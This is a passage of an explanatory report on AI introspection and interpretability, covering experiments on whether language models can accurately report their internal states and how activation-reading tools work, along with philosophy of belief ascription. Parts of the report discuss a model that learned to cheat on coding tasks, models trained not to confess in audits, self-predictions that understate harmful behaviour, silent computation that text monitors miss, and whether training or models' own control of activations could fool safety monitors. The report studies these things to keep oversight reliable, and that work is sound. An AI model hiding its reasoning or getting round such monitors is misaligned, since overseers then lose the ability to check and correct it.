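The researchers suggest that the model may simulate itself by computing the answer it would give and then checking whether that answer is even. This would be privileged access, but of limited use to a developer, who can get the same information by running the prompt. Self-simulation also wouldn't reveal why the model prefers one answer to another. The ability didn't extend to long outputs such as stories, and training for it didn't make models better at related tasks.

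### Noticing an injected concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for grounding directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). A researcher can get a direction for a concept such as lightning by recording the model's activation just before it responds to "Tell me about lightning" and subtracting the average activation for other concepts. Lindsey told Claude that he might inject a thought into its activations, added such a direction in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

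With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed that a concept had been injected into its activations and named it in about 20% of trials, and it very rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. The researcher knows which concept he injected, and the prompt doesn't mention it, so a correct answer must depend on the altered activations. But because the model misses about 80% of injections, its failure to report one is little evidence that none occurred.

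Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this experiment tests privileged access, but they doubt that it shows a model monitoring its own states, because the model might only be detecting that something is unusual. They added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. They couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models this way, so they used open models.

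Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much as Claude had on the original task. But when the only options were an injected thought or no intervention, they often labelled the obsession prompts as injections too. That may be reasonable, since the prompt had also steered the model towards a concept. In a more telling test, the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third option. Llama then did little better than chance at telling the three kinds of trial apart, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

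Singh and colleagues also cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who argue that models can detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Such detection could still be useful to an auditor as a warning, but it doesn't justify believing a model's account of what it was thinking.

An injected concept is also artificial. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals that arise in their own processing, and found that the components that detect anomalies also contribute to these reports. The same components may therefore serve both purposes, at least after training, but the study leaves open whether untrained models have privileged access.

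### When faithful reports appear

Atkinson's team studied reports about preferences that a model had learned from examples. They trained versions of Qwen3 32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had five numerical weights, which they drew at random so that common sense wouldn't help. To score an option, they rescaled each of its attributes to between 0 and 1, multiplied it by the character's weight for that attribute and added up the results.

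For a simplified example with two attributes, suppose Gregor Samsa's weights for washing machines are −100 for price and −50 for noise. A machine with a price of 0.8 and a noise level of 0.2 scores −80 − 10 = −90. One with a price of 0.3 and a noise level of 0.6 scores −30 − 30 = −60, so he prefers the second. The training data included which option each character preferred, but not the weights.

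In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights it used, then compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. At an early checkpoint, the inferred weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights but only at about 0.25 with the stated ones. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to make the choices long before it could describe the weights behind them, and it learned to describe them without any training in self-report.

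To find out what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from one layer after another. In the later version, the preferences were stored five to six layers earlier. They suspect the model already had mechanisms for putting information into words, but that these can only use information available early enough. Another experiment supports this. The smaller Qwen3 14B couldn't report its preferences faithfully when all 40 layers were trained, but it did much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 were.

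The delay may not be general. A large Gemma model learned to report faithfully without the delay, and Qwen didn't show the same early failure when it could write out its reasoning before answering. The experiment also doesn't establish privileged access, since the researchers could infer the weights by watching a model make 16 choices. But it does suggest that a model can reliably act on a preference it is unable to report, even with no motive to conceal it.

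### Answers an outsider could have given

Some apparent introspection needs no access to internal states. A well-known case involves sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The software divides the model's score for each word by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. If one word scores 1 higher than another, it is about 7.4 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 1.6 times as likely at 2.

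Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini to write a sentence and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature helped cause the answer. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that such judgements follow the style of the text instead of the actual setting. Models judged their own temperature no better than another model did from the same text, and neither did better than chance.

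The software applies the temperature after the model computes its scores, so the activations don't store it. But the model could still have had an advantage, because its activations carry information about the probability it assigned to each word, and a run of improbable words suggests a high temperature. The models apparently didn't use this information.

An earlier study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025), compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they give to sentences. It found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. The similarity matters because closely related models often agree for reasons unrelated to introspection.

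Li Ji-An and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could monitor their own activations. They trained a probe on a model's activations to distinguish sentences describing unethical acts from sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They then divided the probe's scores into two groups and labelled each sentence with its group. After seeing some of the labelled sentences, the model predicted the labels of new ones well, even though the labels came from its activations.

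Singh and colleagues point out that the model could succeed by associating one label with unethical acts. To remove this clue, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations and gave each sentence a score, but the scores no longer tracked ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The model might still have access to directions that mean something to it, but its original success isn't evidence of that.

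Ji-An's team had also used labels based on the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh's team found that a simple classifier that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it, could predict these labels as well as the model could. The same objection applies to a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt had more influence on their activations. For a prompt that falsely named Rome as the capital of France, a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models.

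### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Developers are more likely to ask how a model would behave under pressure than which direction its activations point in. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models' answers to such questions using nine sets of behavioural tests, which covered lying, bias, misuse of tools and other problems. One test measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked models to predict these rates, then correlated the predictions with the models' measured behaviour.

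| What the prediction is based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
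| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Averaging many answers cancels out some of their errors, so the figure of 0.35 doesn't mean that other models know more about the target. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, an advantage of only 0.02. This advantage was no clearer for the most capable models.

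One possible explanation is that all the models behave alike, which would leave a model little to know that is specific to itself. The models did behave almost alike on the test of academic ability, but on some of the agent tests, almost all the reliable variation was specific to the model. In those tests, though, the models saw only the opening situation and had to predict how a long interaction would go.

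On tests where a high rate is harmful, models consistently predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, with a difference of 15 percentage points. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak reassurance, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

These results seem to conflict with those of Binder's team, but the two teams asked models for different things. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single answer is represented in the computation that produces it, so training can connect a report to it, but how often a model gives in across hundreds of conversations isn't represented in any one computation. When the researchers trained models on the models' own records, the models got better at narrow predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting. Barez's team similarly conclude from the wider evidence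 that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

### How much can a model report?

Even a perfectly honest model could report only the information that its mechanisms for producing words can access. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tries to measure this information using the Jacobian lens, which finds the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that a small selection of information becomes available to many processes at once, including speech.

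The lens picks out at most 10% of the variation in activations, so the researchers tested whether the model can also use the rest to report what it is thinking of. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They recorded the model's full representation of each concept and split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held 6% to 7% of the variation.

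The researchers then replaced the model's choice with another concept from the same category. Swapping only the lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. That smaller effect disappeared when they kept the new concept from re-entering the lens part at later layers.

The 6% and 10% figures are shares of variation, which measures how much the numbers change, not how much information they carry. They therefore don't show what fraction of its knowledge a model can report. The lens also selects directions by their effect on the model's words, so we should expect those directions to influence reports. It is more surprising that the remainder has so little effect on its own.

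What the model can report also depends on the question. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing any count there made no difference. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The question had brought the count into a form that the model could report, so an accurate answer doesn't show that the count was in that form beforehand.

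Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, see a parallel with people. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that people can introspect to some extent, mostly on slow, step-by-step thinking, and otherwise often invent explanations. It also mentions an earlier Anthropic finding that a model's account of how it adds has little to do with how it gets the answer. In that research, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Dehaene and colleagues caution that researchers haven't yet documented this mismatch well enough.

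### Using activations to check a self-report

Researchers can sometimes test whether a model's self-report is grounded without knowing whether it is true. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the preferences of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its preferences faithfully. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to a model's choices and to its self-reports, then compared the two patterns using a measure that is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

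The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful models. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The researchers also switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many of the trained components to recover the same amount.

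This method works even if nobody can understand the report, but it isn't ready to be used to judge individual models. The two groups' scores overlap, and a low score is only weak evidence that a report is unfaithful. A model might also be a "correct confabulator", the researchers' term for a model that reports accurately through a process unrelated to its choices. The researchers could show that the method worked only because they could compare each model's reports with its actual choices.

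### Using a self-report to decide what to look for

Outsiders can sometimes see what a model will report about itself before it reports it. In one of the workspace experiments, the researchers told Claude that they might have implanted a thought, then began its answer for it with a claim to have detected one. They hadn't implanted anything, but Claude's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the prompt, at the comma after "If so". The researchers guessed that Claude was drawing on whatever the lens showed at that comma. When they added the lens direction for "lightning" there, Claude reported lightning, and in most trials it reported whichever concept they had added.

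Claude's claim to have detected an implanted thought was false, because the researchers had written that claim for it. But the word that followed was a useful clue about what Claude was representing. Someone who ignored everything the model said about itself would have missed that clue.

But the agreement between the lens and the report wasn't independent confirmation, because the lens finds words that the model is disposed to say and so should often match what the model says. If a self-report and a reading are each wrong 20% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If the same fault causes both errors, they could be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement would add no evidence. A verbaliser built from a copy of the model raises the same problem.

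The later experiment with "lightning" was a better check because the researchers chose the concept and could have got a different result. For a claim about behaviour, an investigator can go further and test it without relying on the model's self-reports, by editing the prompt and counting answers as Karvonen's team did. If a model says it refused a request because the user seemed to be a child, the investigator can remove the signs of the user's age and see whether the model refuses less often.

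Listening to the model still has a cost, because testing false leads takes time, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

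## Could a model's internal states come to mislead the reader?

A reading of a model's activations doesn't depend on what the model says, but it does depend on the activations still meaning what they meant when researchers built the tool. The argument that this makes the reading conditional goes as follows:

1. A tool reads an activation by means of a link between patterns of numbers and what they represent, which researchers learned from examples.
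2. They studied those examples when nothing favoured breaking the link.
3. Later training, or the model's own control over its activations, might break it.
4. So the reading is independent of the model only as long as the link holds.

The conclusion follows from the premises. How much a developer should worry depends on how likely the link is to break and whether anyone would notice.

### The link between activations and content

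Probes and verbalisers clearly use a link they learned from examples. This is less obvious for the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to output, because researchers compute the lens from the model's weights. But people still have to learn what those words indicate.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a finished model with its base model, an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. Both models read a message from a user who said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. Partway through the user's sentence, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for the base model, but "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the finished one. Someone who had learned from the base model that the words in the lens reflect what the user is saying would misread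 the finished model, and might think it represented the user as frightened. Later training had changed what the model represents while it reads a user's message, though nobody had tried to mislead the reader.

Researchers mostly calibrate their tools on ordinary text or statements with known labels, where nothing favours breaking the link between a model's activations and what they represent. Auditing games are a partial exception because the organisers train models not to confess, but this training puts more pressure on what the models say than on their activations.

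A link can weaken even without such pressure. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, had models repeat one sentence throughout a conversation and scored their activations with probes for deception, truthfulness and other concepts. The scores drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale, even when the feedback the models received was random. An alarm threshold set on short conversations could therefore give quite different results on long ones. Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools can fail silently in this way, since a monitor that no longer tracks its concept doesn't produce an error message.

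### Training pressure

*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that some activation-based detectors have proved unreliable in experiments where researchers optimised models against them. Barez and colleagues add that capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist analysis, though they describe this as a possibility, not an observed behaviour.

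Some ways of using a detector during development make its readings less reliable than others do. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, half of which turn out to be deceptive, and has a detector that flags 90% of deceptive versions and 10% of honest ones. Five deceptive versions and 45 honest ones pass, so a version that passes has a one in ten chance of being deceptive. The chance is the same if the developer discards each flagged version and trains a new one from scratch until one passes. The detector works as well as before, but the developer can't treat the final version's pass as further evidence of honesty, because the process was always going to end with a version that passed.

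If the developer instead adjusts a single version until the detector stops flagging it, the one in ten figure no longer applies, because the detector's error rates were measured on versions that nobody had adjusted to pass it. The adjustment may have removed only the pattern the detector responds to.

Training can also change a reading when it targets only the model's words. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 partly complete ten thousand tasks, then interrupted it with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it only on answers to these questions, and the answers drew on the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Afterwards the model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed these concepts from the activations,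 so the words reflected something that affected behaviour. Training a model to say reassuring things can therefore put reassuring words in the lens, and an auditor would need to intervene on the activations to learn whether the model's behaviour depends on them.

There is also evidence that a reading can survive training that isn't directed at it. The same researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then had safety training, which only partly fixed the problem. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" hardly ever appeared in the lens for a normal model. They appeared often for the cheating model, and less often but still clearly after the safety training, so the lens still showed signs of the remaining problem. The words weren't a precise measure of cheating, though, because they were already common when the model had only read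 documents about cheating, before it was trained on the real tasks where it learned to cheat.

### Silent arithmetic

A model might also change its own activations. Every model does this in a trivial sense, since its weights determine what it represents. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests for something closer to intentional control, where an instruction or incentive changes what a model represents while it does another task.

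In the global workspace study, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while focusing on working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven" in later layers. In the last few layers it showed the rest of "crookedly", which Claude was about to write. The copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

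The researchers ran many trials with other sums and with concepts such as citrus fruits. When the prompt didn't mention the target, the target almost never appeared in the lens. When they told the model to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and larger models tended to do better. When they told the model to ignore the target, it appeared less often, but still more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. People similarly have trouble not thinking about a white bear when someone tells them not to.

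The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction to do a calculation that its output neither needs nor reveals. Someone who monitors only the text would miss such a calculation. But the lens displayed Claude's silent arithmetic step by step, so the experiment isn't evidence that a model can fool someone who reads its activations. In the Texas brain-decoding study, by contrast, volunteers made the decoder's output useless by imagining animals.

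It is also unclear how voluntary the arithmetic was. The researchers asked for it, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would do this for reasons of its own. They found that mentioning a concept can make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. The prompt contained neither "nine" nor "seven", so Claude must have done the arithmetic, but seeing the expression may have been enough to trigger the calculation.

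### Keeping a concept out

To hide a concept, a model would need to keep it out of its activations, or at least out of the part the tool reads. Claude was bad at this in a test with 40 concepts, in which researchers told it not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept reached the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of these trials and words such as "failure" in 93%, but neither appeared when the researchers told Claude to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its own failure, though the words may just be a response to the instruction.

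Kowalski and colleagues found more control in 25 open models. Every model could strengthen a concept such as bread while copying a neutral sentence, and most could bring it back to about its usual level when told not to think about it. The two results may differ partly because Kowalski's team averaged over the whole sentence, whereas in the test of Claude a single appearance of the concept counted as a failure. The control was crude, since no model could confine a concept to a particular layer. Bigger models weren't reliably better at control than smaller ones. But in two families of models whose earlier versions were available, control increased during ordinary training, although no stage was designed to teach it.

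However, these models did not need to use the concept of bread. If someone tells a model not to think about bread, and a tool then doesn't find the concept in its activations, the tool may be right. A reading misleads only if the model keeps using information that the tool misses. Kowalski and colleagues also caution that concepts such as deception may be spread more widely through the activations and therefore be harder to control.

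Outside an experiment, nobody is likely to tell a model which concept to suppress, but it might still learn to control its internal states from feedback, as people can learn to control the firing of a single neuron if they see a signal from it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* tested this by having four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score from a probe on its activations and had to raise it without being told what it measured. The fixed sentence kept models from changing the score through word choice, which was possible when Li Ji-An's team let models choose their words. None of the four models showed reliable control. In the sentiment tests, the probe's output rose over time even when the scores given to the model were random.

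Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with ten models and 42 ways of scoring activations. Seven models showed no control over their scores. The other three shifted their scores in the right direction, but the gap between trying to raise a score and trying to lower it was only 0.4 to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. When models could write their own sentences, the effects were as large as 24 points, but they were similar when another model wrote the sentences, so the choice of words probably explains much of the difference. No model learned to lower safety monitors' scores on average. All ten models were fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion weights, and larger ones might do better.

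*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that, when asked, Claude has trouble changing patterns outside the part of its activations that the lens reads. The lens may therefore read the part of a model that responds most to instructions, and a probe that reads another part may be harder to mislead.

### Why a distorted reading is hard to sustain

Deliberate deception by a model is difficult partly because its weights can't change unless someone changes them. The developer can save a copy, rerun an old conversation years later, and apply a tool that didn't exist at the time. The saved model can't adjust its activations in response to the new tool. But rerunning it also reproduces any distortion that training had already caused.

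Training can also make a model's activations misleading without the model knowing which tool the developer will use. If training rewards a model when a detector doesn't fire, it can produce activations that don't set the detector off, even if the model represents nothing about detectors. Moths can similarly evolve to match the bark they rest on without knowing what birds see. Not knowing the tool is a real obstacle when a model is trying to deliberately fool a reader, and even knowing may not help much, since the models in Baldelli's fixed-sentence tests rarely did better when the researchers explained how the score worked.

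The best objection is that information that drives behaviour has to be somewhere in the model. If a model acts one way when it recognises a test and another way when it doesn't, its activations must differ at some point between the input and the output. Training can't remove that difference without removing the difference in behaviour, so a thorough enough reader should be able to find it.

But the information may be in a form that a particular tool doesn't read. Claude broke lines at the right width without any count appearing in the lens, and it completed a passage with a suitable adjective without the word "adjective" appearing there. The word appeared only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next.

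A tool may also read information that the model doesn't use, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out. A model might therefore hold the same information in two forms, one that a tool can read and another that later layers use. If training changed only the readable form, the reading would become wrong while the behaviour stayed the same. Ordinary test questions might not expose this, as they don't expose the human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

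An intervention might expose such a distortion. If changing a direction used to change the model's behaviour and no longer does, the tool is probably reading something that the model has stopped using. The objection therefore matters in practice, because a developer who suspects a distortion can look for the missing information with other tools, but the developer needs some reason to suspect one.

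### What preserves a reading's value

The most important precaution is not to train on a tool's output. Kowalski and colleagues advise against training models to satisfy activation monitors, or to do well on their own test of activation control, because this could hide a problem instead of removing it. Developers can still act on what a tool shows them. Correcting faulty training examples, such as those behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, carries little of this risk, because it addresses a cause that people can check without the tool. The risk grows if developers keep making changes until the reading looks right.

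Since some pressure is hard to avoid, developers can keep some tools in reserve and never use them to shape training or choose between versions. A tool is no longer in reserve once developers start adjusting the model in response to its results. If the regular detector stops finding a concept after a round of training but a reserve tool still finds it, the regular detector has probably stopped working. The comparison is most useful when the tools work in different ways, because two probes trained on the same examples may fail together. Barez and colleagues recommend combining several independent methods, including tests of behaviour.

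Finally, researchers need to repeat the calibration after each round of training, because even training unrelated to a tool can change what its readings mean. They can train known facts into a copy of the new model, check whether the tool still finds them, and rerun the interventions that first showed what a direction does. The checks should include long conversations as well as short ones, given the drift that Baldelli's team found. Kowalski and colleagues also recommend measuring how well each new generation of models can control its activations, since size and general ability don't predict this well.

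When researchers recalibrate a tool, they can test it only on questions whose answers they already know. A tool that still reads harmless facts correctly may no longer detect a concept that training encouraged the model to conceal. Tests with implanted secrets come closer to that situation, but researchers have to guess what kind of concealment to imitate.

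## Is there one right answer about what a model believes?

Even if a developer could record every activation a model computes, and knew that nothing had distorted them, someone would still have to decide what the numbers mean. Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, when they asked how anyone could work out what a complete stranger means and believes. Several concluded that more than one answer would always fit the evidence.

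### Starting from nothing

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She can test this by pointing at other rabbits, asking "Gavagai?" and seeing whether the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts joined together and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" meant either of those, the speaker would agree on exactly the same occasions.

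The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if "gavagai" means a whole rabbit and no if it means a rabbit part. But to ask this, she has to know which of the speaker's words means "same", and she could translate that word as "belongs with" and still take "gavagai" to mean a rabbit part. Quine called translating a wholly unfamiliar language radical translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he concluded that no expression has a uniquely correct translation, meaning or reference.

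Quine's student Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). Knowing what a speaker believes would let us work out what his sentences mean, and vice versa, but at the start we know neither. Davidson's "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974) therefore argues that an interpreter has to work out both together.

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true, which she can often identify before she knows what they mean. If someone agrees to "Es regnet" when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, she has a good clue to its meaning. But agreement shows what a speaker holds true only if the speaker is sincere. With a language model, the method would rely on the model's statements, and a model trained to deny a secret would give the interpreter bad evidence.

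Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, starts from richer evidence. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his physical history and how some of these facts depend on others, but nothing about his beliefs, desires or meanings. This is much closer to the evidence researchers have about a neural network, since they can record its activations and also find out what would have happened if those activations had been different.

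Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and life history first, and then what his words mean. Lewis assumes that Karl is generally truthful, but he needs this assumption mainly to interpret the words. Someone who only wanted to know Karl's beliefs could do most of the inference without trusting anything he said.

### What charity adds

Even complete physical knowledge of a system leaves a choice between different accounts of what it believes. Suppose Karl picks up an umbrella on his way out. He may think it is going to rain and want to stay dry, or he may think that umbrellas attract rain and want to get wet. Either explanation makes his action sensible. Watching him for longer would rule out some strange explanations, but an interpreter can often keep ascribing a strange belief to him by also ascribing an equally strange desire.

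Philosophers choose among the remaining explanations using the principle of charity. In Davidson's version, the interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. Lewis instead has her ascribe the beliefs and desires we would have had in the speaker's place, including the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. The interpreter can't derive this principle from measurements of the speaker, because she needs it to interpret those measurements.

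The two versions can lead to different conclusions about what a language model believes. For example, a Gemini model kept claiming to be Qwen after a system prompt identified it as Qwen. Davidson's version counts somewhat against ascribing to Gemini the false belief that it is Qwen, while Lewis's version supports ascribing it because a person with no better evidence might make the same mistake.

McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that ascribing beliefs requires charity. If it did, he argues, anyone with beliefs would be guaranteed to have mostly true ones. Traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, would then not arise, which he considers absurd.

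Charity requires the model to resemble its interpreter. This is a problem for safety audits, because auditors are looking for unusual beliefs and goals, and charity counts against ascribing them to the model. But charity doesn't require the model to be honest, so it isn't a fifth way of relying on the model's cooperation.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis, 1983), Lewis wrote that he had posed the problem of interpretation in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl, the person being interpreted, were the only one of his kind. An interpreter can also consider how similar states work in other people. A language model's kind is less clear. It could be other copies of the model, all transformers, or the people who wrote its training text.

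### Beliefs as patterns

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a thing has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by assuming that it acts rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He calls this strategy the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can use it to predict that the program will protect its queen, without knowing anything about the code. In his view, if the strategy works this well for something, there is no further fact to discover about whether it really has beliefs.

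Daniel Dennett's 1991 article "Real Patterns" compares beliefs to patterns in noisy data. The patterns are real because anyone who ignores them loses a simple way to make predictions. But two observers may pick out slightly different patterns, each with its own exceptions, and there may be no fact about which observer is right.

If Dennett is correct, a researcher could search a model's activations for a belief and not find it, even though the model has it. He discusses a chess program that got its queen out early. Its opponents could usefully say that it thought it should do this, but no line of its code contained such a rule. Similarly, a model might behave as if it believed that users are usually careless, without any one direction in its activations that represents this.

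Reading activations is still useful on Dennett's view. The pattern includes what the model would do in circumstances that haven't arisen yet, and evidence from inside the model can help predict this when observers have seen too little of its behavior.

### From concepts to beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's project to AI. Lewis admitted that interpreting Karl from the physical facts was not a real-life task, but the task is nearly realistic for a neural network, because researchers can know its weights, activations, inputs and outputs almost completely. Chalmers asks how to get from these facts to the network's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards something that can be true or false. For example, a person can believe that it is hot outside, hope that it is, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

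We can't determine what a model believes just from which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we still don't know the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents a demographic group being refused loans might believe that this often happens or be trying to bring it about.

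Chalmers proposes a long-term goal he calls thought logging, which means recording a system's most important attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a particular queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. Nobody has a reliable way to produce such a log. In an early step in 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to match each name with its country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only the kinds the researchers had chosen in advance.

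Anyone who writes such a log also needs a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers explains that most theories appeal to information, use or both. On the information principle, a state represents cats if it tends to occur when cats are present, and probes test for this. On the use principle, a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats, which interventions can test. Chalmers reports that neither principle is widely held to be enough alone. The information principle works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the way a state is used often fits several interpretations.

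In one of Chalmers's examples, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Even though the researchers made the change themselves, there may be no definite answer to whether the model believed the tower was in Rome. For models whose answers depend on how a question is worded, Chalmers suggests borrowing Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", which describes people who lack a definite belief.

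Activations may also be insufficient to settle what a model believes, because what a belief is about can depend on the world outside the model. Hilary Putnam made this point with an imaginary planet where the liquid in the lakes looks like water but has a different chemical composition. An exact copy of you on that planet would use the word "water" for that liquid. Similarly, two copies of a model that read identical emails about an engineer called Kyle have the same activations, but if one set of emails comes from a real company and the other from a test designer, only the first copy has beliefs about a real person.

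Chalmers replies that interpreters can include facts about the environment, or describe the content in terms that are true of both cases, such as "the clear liquid around here". The second option is usually enough for predicting behaviour, because the two copies will respond to the emails the same way.

### Four requirements for a truth direction

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an internal state should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. To see how they work, suppose a researcher has found a direction that may represent truth, with positive scores for "true" and negative for "false".

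*Accuracy* requires the scores to be right about things the model should know. "Paris is in France" might score 4 and "Paris is in Japan" −4. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this requirement to charity. They assume that a capable model has many true beliefs, because otherwise its beliefs would not help explain its success. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, not on claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct." On settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online.

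*Coherence* requires the scores of related sentences to be logically consistent. "Paris is not in France" should get a negative score, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score about the same as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The researcher can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the direction shouldn't give high scores to both claims. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because scores that track other properties can also be coherent, as critics of Contrast-Consistent Search found.

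*Uniformity* requires the same direction to indicate truth across different subjects. If a positive score meant "true" for cities but "false" for plants, the researcher wouldn't know how to read the score for a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic because a model could track truth differently for every subject, but people would have trouble finding and using such a representation. They also cite some weak evidence that current models lack uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction can differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

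*Use* requires the model to rely on the direction as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. After the model recommends the umbrella, the researcher shifts its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because it gives some protection, the direction is probably working as a belief would. If the model writes nonsense instead, the researcher may only have damaged it.

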